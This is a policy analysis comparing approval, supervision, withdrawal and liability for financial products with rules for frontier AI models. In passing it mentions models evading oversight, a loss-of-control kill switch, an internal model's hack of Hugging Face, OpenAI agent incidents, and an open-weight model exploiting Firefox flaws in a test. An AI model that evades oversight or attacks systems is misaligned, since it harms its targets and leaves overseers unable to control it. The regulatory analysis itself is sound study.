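### Few developers, many customers

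Frontier models are less likely to produce the flood of applications that Omarova feared. The roughly five frontier developers released six models in three months in 2026, a rate of 24 a year, while the CFTC approved about 67 contracts a year in the late 1990s. If each developer also made one substantial change a month, that would add only 60 reviews a year, though reviewing a frontier model takes much more work than reviewing a hazelnut contract. Regulators can also decide more easily which firms to watch, because training a frontier model is so expensive that the leading developers are well known before anything goes wrong.

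Carpenter and Ezell point out that a company that deploys a model may make decisions that change the model's risks, such as how to monitor users. Regulators might therefore want to approve the deployer's plans as well as the developer's. But many deployers lack the expertise for rigorous tests, and the developer keeps much of the information they would need. An agency also could not review thousands of deployers, so it would have to test the model with the most powerful tools and frameworks they were likely to build.

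### A model that nobody has bought

A derivative needs two parties, so one that a bank has designed but not sold exposes nobody to a loss. A rule that applies at the sale is therefore early enough to prevent all the harm. An AI model, by contrast, can be used the day its training ends, and its first user is usually the company that made it.

The best evidence on internal use comes from METR's study of Anthropic in the autumn of 2026, which estimated that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as before. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the team spent 11 weeks examining performance data for released and unreleased models, computing and staffing records, and interviews with about 15 employees. The researchers were confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the acceleration. They tentatively attributed about 80 percent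 of it to help from AI. On the simplest reading, Anthropic would be improving its models about 1.2 times as fast as before without that help.

That imprecise estimate falls to 1.4 times the earlier pace when the analysis includes other developers' models. Much of the evidence also comes from tasks with clear answers. But METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop the acceleration over the next year. Anthropic could use a model for research without selling it, so a rule that applied only at release would not affect most of this.

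Internal models can also do harm directly, as the hacking of Hugging Face showed, or be stolen. Selling a model to the public adds millions of users, some of them malicious, but an unreleased model may be more capable and have weaker safeguards.

Outsiders have little right to check any of this. Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that Anthropic invited METR in and kept the right to redact what METR published. METR takes no payment for such work, though the companies give it access to models and credit to run them. While the study was under way, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, urged the industry to slow the improvement of its models, even though his own company was speeding up. A developer that slows down alone may fall behind, so this need not be hypocritical, but it suggests that appeals for restraint will not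 substitute for a rule.

An agency with full access could still struggle to decide whether a model needs approval. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the company's models as of July 15 were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. If crossing that threshold had required permission, the two sides would have argued about whether the law applied before they considered whether the models were safe.

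### How far behind are downloadable models?

Open-weight models create another way around approval, because a user who cannot get a refused model can download a slightly older equivalent. The value of refusing a closed model therefore depends on how long it takes for an open-weight equivalent to be released.

On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese developer Moonshot. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) reports that the first public closed model to reach the same score on an index combining many tests was Claude Fable 5.1, about three months (93 days) earlier. The gap was longer on a cybersecurity index from the research group Epoch AI, where the top open-weight model scored at the level closed models had reached six to seven months before (Barry, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*).

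The two figures probably differ mainly because they measure different skills. Epoch AI puts the average gap in general ability since January 2026 at four months, which is close to Raschka's figure. Its cybersecurity estimate also predates the release of Kimi's parameters. Mantell and Stewart (2026) summarized that estimate in *The Epoch Brief* on October 23, and Moonshot released the parameters on November 4. The leading open-weight model in the estimate was GLM-5.3. If Kimi is also better than GLM-5.3 at hacking, the gap may have narrowed since.

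The measured gap between open and closed models also depends on the test. *How far behind are open models?* uses 17 benchmarks and finds that open models trail by roughly 8 to 10 months on private tests but only 4 to 6 on public ones, perhaps because developers can train their models to do well on questions they have seen. Private tests are probably the better guide for an agency worried about misuse.

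Estimates from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) suggest that the gap in hacking ability between open-weight and frontier models has shrunk. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports that AISI puts the gap at four to seven months for leading open-weight models such as GLM-5.2, down from six to ten months for most of 2025.

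If an American agency had refused to approve a closed model in 2026, criminals could probably have downloaded an open-weight model about as good at hacking within four to seven months. The refusal might have delayed them a little longer, because developers of open-weight models could not have trained on the unreleased model's answers.

A model that is half a year behind the frontier can still be dangerous. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report a controlled test in which GLM-5.3 broke into six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each. It identified the flaws from fixes that Firefox's developers had written but that had not yet reached users.

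Once an American company publishes a model's parameters, an agency can no longer do anything about that release. Users can remove the safeguards, copy the model and run it in private. The Decoder quotes AISI as calling this "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse." Before release, the agency should therefore disregard the safeguards and test the model as the most determined user could alter it. Researchers are trying to make models harder to alter in harmful ways, but in 2024 Carpenter and Ezell considered it an open question how far this would solve the problem.

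Even a strict review can achieve little if Americans can download better foreign models. Raschka ranks Amazon's Ergo as the best American open-weight model, 177 days behind the best closed models and about three months behind China's Kimi. If an agency had refused to approve Ergo, Americans could still have downloaded Kimi, so the refusal would have done little for safety unless Ergo had some dangerous skill that Kimi lacked.

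### What one country can stop

Omarova would make unapproved financial products void, which helps a national rule work because a derivative is worth little if no court will make the loser pay. A dealer can respond by moving the trade to a country whose courts will enforce it, much as business moved to markets without an approval rule in the 1990s. Both sides of the trade still need a court somewhere, whereas a downloaded AI model works without any court's enforcement.

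An American agency could still forbid American companies to sell or host an unapproved Chinese model. Most hospitals and banks would obey, but thieves and attackers abroad would not, so the ban could leave defenders with worse tools than their attackers.

The United States has more influence over the chips that foreign developers need. Bogaart and colleagues report that 72 percent of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States since 2022 and about 10 percent to China. US export controls require a license to sell advanced chips to China, but a Chinese developer could still rent them in a data center in another country. Controls meant to slow foreign models therefore have to cover remote use as well as sales.

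If tighter controls doubled the time between Moonshot's major releases from six months to a year, its models would be further behind on average, because an open-weight model falls another day behind each day until its successor arrives. Kimi was 64 days behind at its release and 93 days behind a month later. If Moonshot were the only such developer and each of its models came out 64 days behind, the average gap would be about five months with a release every six months and about eight months with a release every year. The actual increase would be smaller if other developers released models between Moonshot's, and larger if Moonshot's models also came out further behind each time.

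Unlike approval, chip controls apply regardless of what a model can do, so they slow harmless models as much as dangerous ones. They also cannot recall parameters that people have already downloaded. But an extra three months of delay would make refusing to approve a model domestically more worthwhile.

### Sale, first internal use or training?

Carpenter and Ezell ask whether approval should come before a large training run, before certain later modifications, or before anyone operates a data center that trains and stores such models. Training is the earliest of these stages that concerns a particular model, and it is hard to hide because it uses so much computing power. But nobody can test a model before it is trained, so an official deciding whether training may begin could judge little more than the size of the run and how well the developer guards against theft. Regulators therefore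 have good reason to make developers register large runs and prove their security first, but they would have a poor basis for deciding at that stage that a model is too dangerous.

Approval at release suits the main danger that most of the 2026 bills address, a criminal using somebody else's model. Release is also the right time to test safeguards against misuse by customers, since the company's own engineers may work without those safeguards. But approval at release comes too late if a model speeds up research or attacks a network before anyone outside the company has used it.

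For the few most capable models, the more important review should therefore come before first internal use, meaning before engineers let a model work on the company's own systems or connect to the internet. By then the developer can test the model, and most of the harm has yet to happen. A shorter review at release could focus on safeguards or, if the developer plans to publish the parameters, on the worst that users could do. Waiting for the earlier review can slow research as well as sales, so that review should cover few models and have a firm deadline.

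It would also leave a gap, because a developer has to test a model's hacking skills before it can apply for approval. One of the July incidents at OpenAI happened during such a test. The law would need separate rules on how securely developers isolate a model while they test it.

Enforcement would also be harder, because a company can let 50 engineers use a model in secret, which it could not do with a sale to the public. An agency would need access to the company's computer records and protection for employees who report violations, and even then it might not learn of a model's first use until weeks later.

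## Would liability, supervision of firms or later withdrawal work better?

Officials who approve a product must predict what it will do, which is hard for a swap and only somewhat easier for an AI model. Governments can also supervise the firm instead of the product, withdraw the product once it proves harmful, or make the seller pay for the damage. Governments have used all three approaches in finance, and lawmakers have proposed or adopted versions of them for AI.

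### Owners who lose first

Banks lend out money from their depositors and their shareholders, and regulators call the shareholders' part capital. Suppose a bank has lent $100 million, using $96 million from depositors and $4 million from shareholders. If borrowers default on $6 million, the shareholders lose all $4 million and the bank can't repay $2 million of what it owes depositors. If shareholders had put in $10 million and depositors $90 million, the same defaults would cost the shareholders $6 million and the depositors nothing.

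A capital requirement sets a minimum for the share of a bank's funding that comes from its owners. This capital absorbs losses whatever product caused them, so regulators do not need to have foreseen the product. Owners with more to lose also have more reason to check what the bank is doing.

Cochrane, who blames the 2008 crisis on runs, would start with the tax system. Companies can deduct the interest they pay on debt but not the dividends they pay to shareholders, so big banks prefer to borrow and then look for ways around the capital rules. He thinks removing this subsidy would be much easier. He later argued that banks should fund risky lending almost entirely with shares. Shareholders cannot start a run because, unlike depositors, they cannot demand their money back from the bank and can only sell their shares to someone else.

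Under capital rules, officials still have to make some judgments about products. The rules usually require less capital against assets that regulators consider safe, which rewards banks for making risky assets look safe. Cochrane notes that banks also got around the rules by moving mortgage securities into separate companies and guaranteeing them off the books. An approval agency might catch some of these tricks, but extra capital helps even when officials miss one.

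### Supervising developers like banks

*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025), a Carnegie Endowment paper, argues that AI law should cover large developers instead of particular models. As an illustration, it suggests covering any company that spends more than $1 billion a year developing general-purpose AI.

They argue that AI developers are more like banks than drug makers. What a drug maker does after selling a pill rarely makes that pill more dangerous, but a lapse in a bank's procedures can make a safe product risky overnight. A review of an AI developer's latest model would miss it if the developer let a foreign government steal a secret training method, failed to notice an employee sabotaging its safety systems, or quietly abolished the committee meant to prevent both.

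Supervising the firm also makes it less important to decide whether a retrained model counts as new, because the developer would report on dangerous abilities in any of its systems at regular intervals and whenever it made a decision that could greatly increase the risk.

Ball and Ramakrishnan also point out that if a law applied only to models with dangerous abilities, developers would have a reason not to look for those abilities. This is a good objection to bills that cover models based on what they can do, but it is weaker if the government runs the tests itself.

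A developer could try to stay below the spending threshold by splitting itself into several companies. Ball and Ramakrishnan answer that courts and bank regulators already know how to treat related companies as one, and that the split would be obvious because there are so few frontier developers. They admit that they have no very good answer for what should happen if small firms learn to build dangerous models.

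Their proposal could be combined with approval, because it mostly concerns which firms the law covers. Congress could define those firms by their spending and still require them to seek permission for each release. The proposal leaves open what duties the firms would have, which could range from disclosure to the constant inspections and operating licenses that nuclear plants need.

The draft bill that Representatives Obernolte and Trahan published in June 2026 falls near the lighter end. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that it would cover frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They would have to publish how they judge catastrophic risk, protect their trained parameters and manage internal use, including the risk that a model evades oversight. They could be fined up to $1 million a day for breaking the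 safety rules. According to Trahan's office, the draft would also create federal standards for audits. Under the FRONTIER Act, which the two introduced seven weeks later, licensed private firms would do the audits.

Such audits resemble bank supervision, since the auditor examines the whole firm while it keeps selling. But a bank that fails an examination still has capital to absorb its losses, and a developer has no equivalent. Congress could make developers hold cash or insurance against the damage their models might cause, as American nuclear operators must. That might pay for a billion-dollar accident, but it could not reverse any deaths, and no insurer could cover a $2 trillion accident.

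Repaired software may be the closest match to capital. A hospital that has fixed its security flaws can better withstand an attack whichever model the attacker used, just as capital absorbs a loss whichever product caused it. Ball and Ramakrishnan favor massive investment in such defenses if dangerous abilities spread. But the repairs would give an AI developer's owners no extra reason to be careful unless they had to pay for damage from attacks that still succeeded.

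### A ban after the losses

A European Union law that took effect in 2018 lets the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) ban or restrict a financial product that is already on sale. Each ban or restriction lapses after three months unless ESMA renews it. ESMA soon used this power against binary options, which pay a fixed sum if a stated event happens, such as a rise in a share index, and usually nothing if it doesn't.

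ESMA's *Product Intervention Analysis Measure on Binary Options* (2018) describes an option that costs €100 at 9:30 a.m. and pays €180 if a share index is higher at 4 p.m. The chance of winning is about even, so the option pays €90 on average and the customer loses an average of €10 per bet. Real options sometimes lasted only minutes, and at one firm the average client made between 100 and 200 trades in a year. On the example's terms, a customer has about a 75 percent chance of having lost money overall after 20 trades and an 86 percent chance after 100.

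Real customers did about as badly. ESMA's *Decisione (UE) 2018/795 dell'Autorità europea degli strumenti finanziari e dei mercati* (2018), the Italian text of the ban, collects figures from national regulators. In a sample of accounts at ten firms in Cyprus, 87 percent lost money in the first eight months of 2017, with an average loss of about €480. In Italy up to 74 percent of customers had significant losses in 2016, averaging about €590. In Britain 81 to 85 percent of accounts lost money.

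ESMA used the same power more gently on contracts for difference, which let customers bet on a price with borrowed money. ESMA's *Additional information on the agreed product intervention measures* (2018) reports that 74 to 89 percent of accounts lost money, with average losses ranging from €1,600 to €29,000. Although these losses were much larger than those on binary options, ESMA only limited the borrowing, capped what customers could lose, and made each seller publish the percentage of its customers' accounts that lost money. It banned binary options because it thought they met no genuine investment need and that milder rules would not fix them.

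The ban took effect on July 2, 2018. ESMA's first review, *European Securities and Markets Authority Decision (EU) 2018/1466* (2018), reported few breaches, though firms outside the EU were approaching European customers and other firms had begun to sell different speculative products. It also exempted options that lasted at least 90 days, came with an approved prospectus and left the seller with no stake in the outcome. German regulators had found no significant harm from these. An approval agency could have made the same exception, but without that evidence. According to ESMA (2020), the ban expired in July 2019 after three renewals, as national measures replaced it.

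The European approach was too slow. ESMA began coordinating work on the sellers in Cyprus in June 2015 and warned the public in July 2016, but the number of active clients in Cyprus still rose from about 140,000 in 2015 to 401,000 in mid-2017. After ESMA asked for evidence on a possible ban, another 165 days passed before the ban began. ESMA's figures imply that customers across the EU lost at most about €250 million a year, so three years of delay cost them up to €750 million.

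An approval agency could have prevented those losses, because the flaw was in the terms. An official needed only to notice that half of €180 is less than €100, and that an all-or-nothing payment is a poor hedge. Binary options are therefore a good argument for requiring approval before sale, even though Europe withdrew them only after they were on sale. Credit default swaps are a better argument for monitoring the market, because their danger depended on the number dealers sold.

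### Recalling a model

The EU also relies on later action for general-purpose AI. Its AI Act has imposed duties on developers since August 2025 but doesn't make them seek approval before release. The European Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce those duties since August 2, 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model, require the developer to reduce a risk, and tell it to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can also fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual revenue, a maximum of almost $2 billion for a company with revenue of $65 billion.

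The office is supposed to use these powers sparingly, and the European Commission describes informal talks about compliance as its first choice. Under the law's text on the Commission's *Article 93* page, the office can order a developer to reduce a risk if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about a danger to the whole EU. The clause on recalls doesn't repeat that condition, but any measure must be necessary and appropriate. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* adds that a developer can offer commitments, which the Commission may make binding.

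The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24 (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). On September 11, after the incidents involving OpenAI's agents, a Commission spokesman said that in extreme cases it could "even recall AI models" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

A recall depends on somebody noticing the problem. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) puts the staff of the unit that evaluates models at 36. Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's work on the AI Act, complained that the EU had learned of the attack on Hugging Face from a company's blog post, according to a Chinese report, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026). The same report describes new channels for public complaints and for whistleblowers. These channels should help, but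 the EU will still depend heavily on what developers choose to tell it.

In the United States, Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced a bill in July 2026 that would require a "kill switch" for the most powerful models. Under the bill, the Department of Homeland Security could order a company to shut down or limit a model in certain emergencies, including a loss of control (Roll Call, *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill*, 2026). The department's cybersecurity agency would decide which companies, models and incidents the law covered.

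A company could be fined up to $2 million a day for not having a kill switch and up to $20 million a day for disobeying a shutdown order. But a developer with revenue of $65 billion a year takes in about $178 million a day, so it could afford to disobey for a while. The requirement to have a switch may matter more than the fines, because a developer with no means of shutting down its model couldn't carry out an order to do so.

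Withdrawal can be quick when the developer runs the model on its own computers. Anthropic switched off Fable on the day it received the Commerce Department's letter, whereas ESMA needed months to stop the sale of binary options.

### Paying for the damage

A company that has to pay for all the harm it causes has good reason to take precautions that cost less than the damages it expects them to prevent, and no official has to work out in advance what those precautions are. But a company can't lose more than it is worth, so liability gives it too little reason to prevent harms larger than that.

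Suppose a developer worth $200 billion is considering a safeguard that costs $300 million and would halve the chance of an accident. The table compares two possible accidents using invented figures.

| | Large accident | Catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Harm | $100 billion | $2 trillion |
| Chance without the safeguard | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Chance with the safeguard | 1 in 200 | 1 in 2,000 |
| Expected harm avoided | $500 million | $1 billion |
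| Expected saving for the company | $500 million | $100 million |
| Is the safeguard worth $300 million to the company? | Yes | No |

The safeguard does twice as much good in the second case, but the company saves only a fifth as much. Liability therefore gives companies the least reason to adopt safeguards where the harm is largest.

Finance has the same problem on a smaller scale, because a dealer that sold too many credit default swaps may be bankrupt by the time its customers sue. Regulators therefore require dealers to hold capital and post collateral, which in effect sets aside part of the damages before anyone is hurt.

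Victims also have to prove what caused their loss. A hospital may never learn which model its attackers used, or whether they could have carried out the attack without one. If victims won compensation for only a fifth of the damage in the large accident, the company's expected saving would fall from $500 million to $100 million, and the safeguard would no longer be worth buying for the company. Courts could correct for this by awarding higher damages when victims win, but they can't take more than the company has.

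California legislators tried to strengthen liability in 2024 with a bill, SB 1047. As Ball and Ramakrishnan describe it, the bill would have required developers to take reasonable care to avoid mass casualties or more than $500 million in damage, and allowed the attorney general to sue those that failed to do so. The governor vetoed it. Developers already owe a duty of care under ordinary accident law, so the bill would partly have spelled out an existing duty.

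### What the states require

California turned to disclosure instead. Its 2025 law requires large frontier developers to publish and follow a safety framework, and to publish a report on each new frontier model. They must normally tell the state about a serious safety incident within 15 days. New York's law has similar duties but sets a 72-hour deadline. Illinois has also passed a frontier AI law. Trahan's office says it wants to bring the three states' standards on transparency, audits and whistleblower protection to the federal level.

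None of these laws requires a developer's precautions to be good enough, according to ARI. A company could comply by publishing a weak framework and following it. Disclosure alone also did little for the customers who kept buying binary options after ESMA's warning. But the state laws can make withdrawal and liability more effective. An incident report can alert officials that a model may need to be withdrawn, and a victim's lawyer can try to hold a developer to its published framework.

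The Obernolte-Trahan draft would block state laws on AI development for three years. States could still regulate how people use AI, and their attorneys general could enforce the new federal standards. ARI's president, Brad Carson, called the block on state laws a "generational mistake" because states could no longer go further than Congress.

### Ten days or three hundred

Withdrawal limits the damage only from the day it takes effect. Let h be the damage a harmful product does each day, t the number of days before it leaves the market, and R the damage that follows even after that. The total loss is

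H = ht + R.

The case for approval is stronger when harm accumulates faster (a higher h), is larger, or is harder to reverse (a higher R). Better early warning and recall weaken that case, because both reduce t. For binary options, h was under €1 million a day across the EU and R was small, so even a slow ban kept total harm below €1 billion.

Suppose a review before release costs the public $1 billion per model in delay and stops 80 percent of harmful models. The next table applies these figures to a hosted model, which stays on the developer's computers, and to an open-weight model. In the first two rows, a harmful model enables $100 million of fraud a day.

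| Model and harm | Chance that the model is harmful | Loss if released | Expected saving from review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted, fraud stops after 10 days | 1 in 20 | $1 billion | $40 million |
| Open-weight, fraud continues for 300 days | 1 in 20 | $30 billion | $1.2 billion |
| Hosted, one customer makes a virus | 1 in 1,000 | $2 trillion | $1.6 billion |

For the hosted model that helps with fraud, the review saves far less than the $1 billion it costs. The developer can watch for suspicious use and switch the model off, so withdrawal works better. The open-weight model is no more capable, but nobody can recall it, and the fraud lasts until banks improve their defenses. Here the review is worth the wait. (Harmless models that the review blocked by mistake would add to its cost.)

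Even a kill switch that worked within an hour could come too late to stop the virus, so the review is again worth the delay. But this result depends on a probability that nobody can measure. If the probability were 1 in 2,000 instead of 1 in 1,000, the review would save an expected $800 million, which is less than it would cost.

The case for reviewing the open-weight model also depends on what other developers do. If a foreign company would publish an equally capable model 100 days later, refusing the American one would prevent only 100 days of fraud, totaling $10 billion. The expected saving would fall to $400 million, less than half the cost of the wait.
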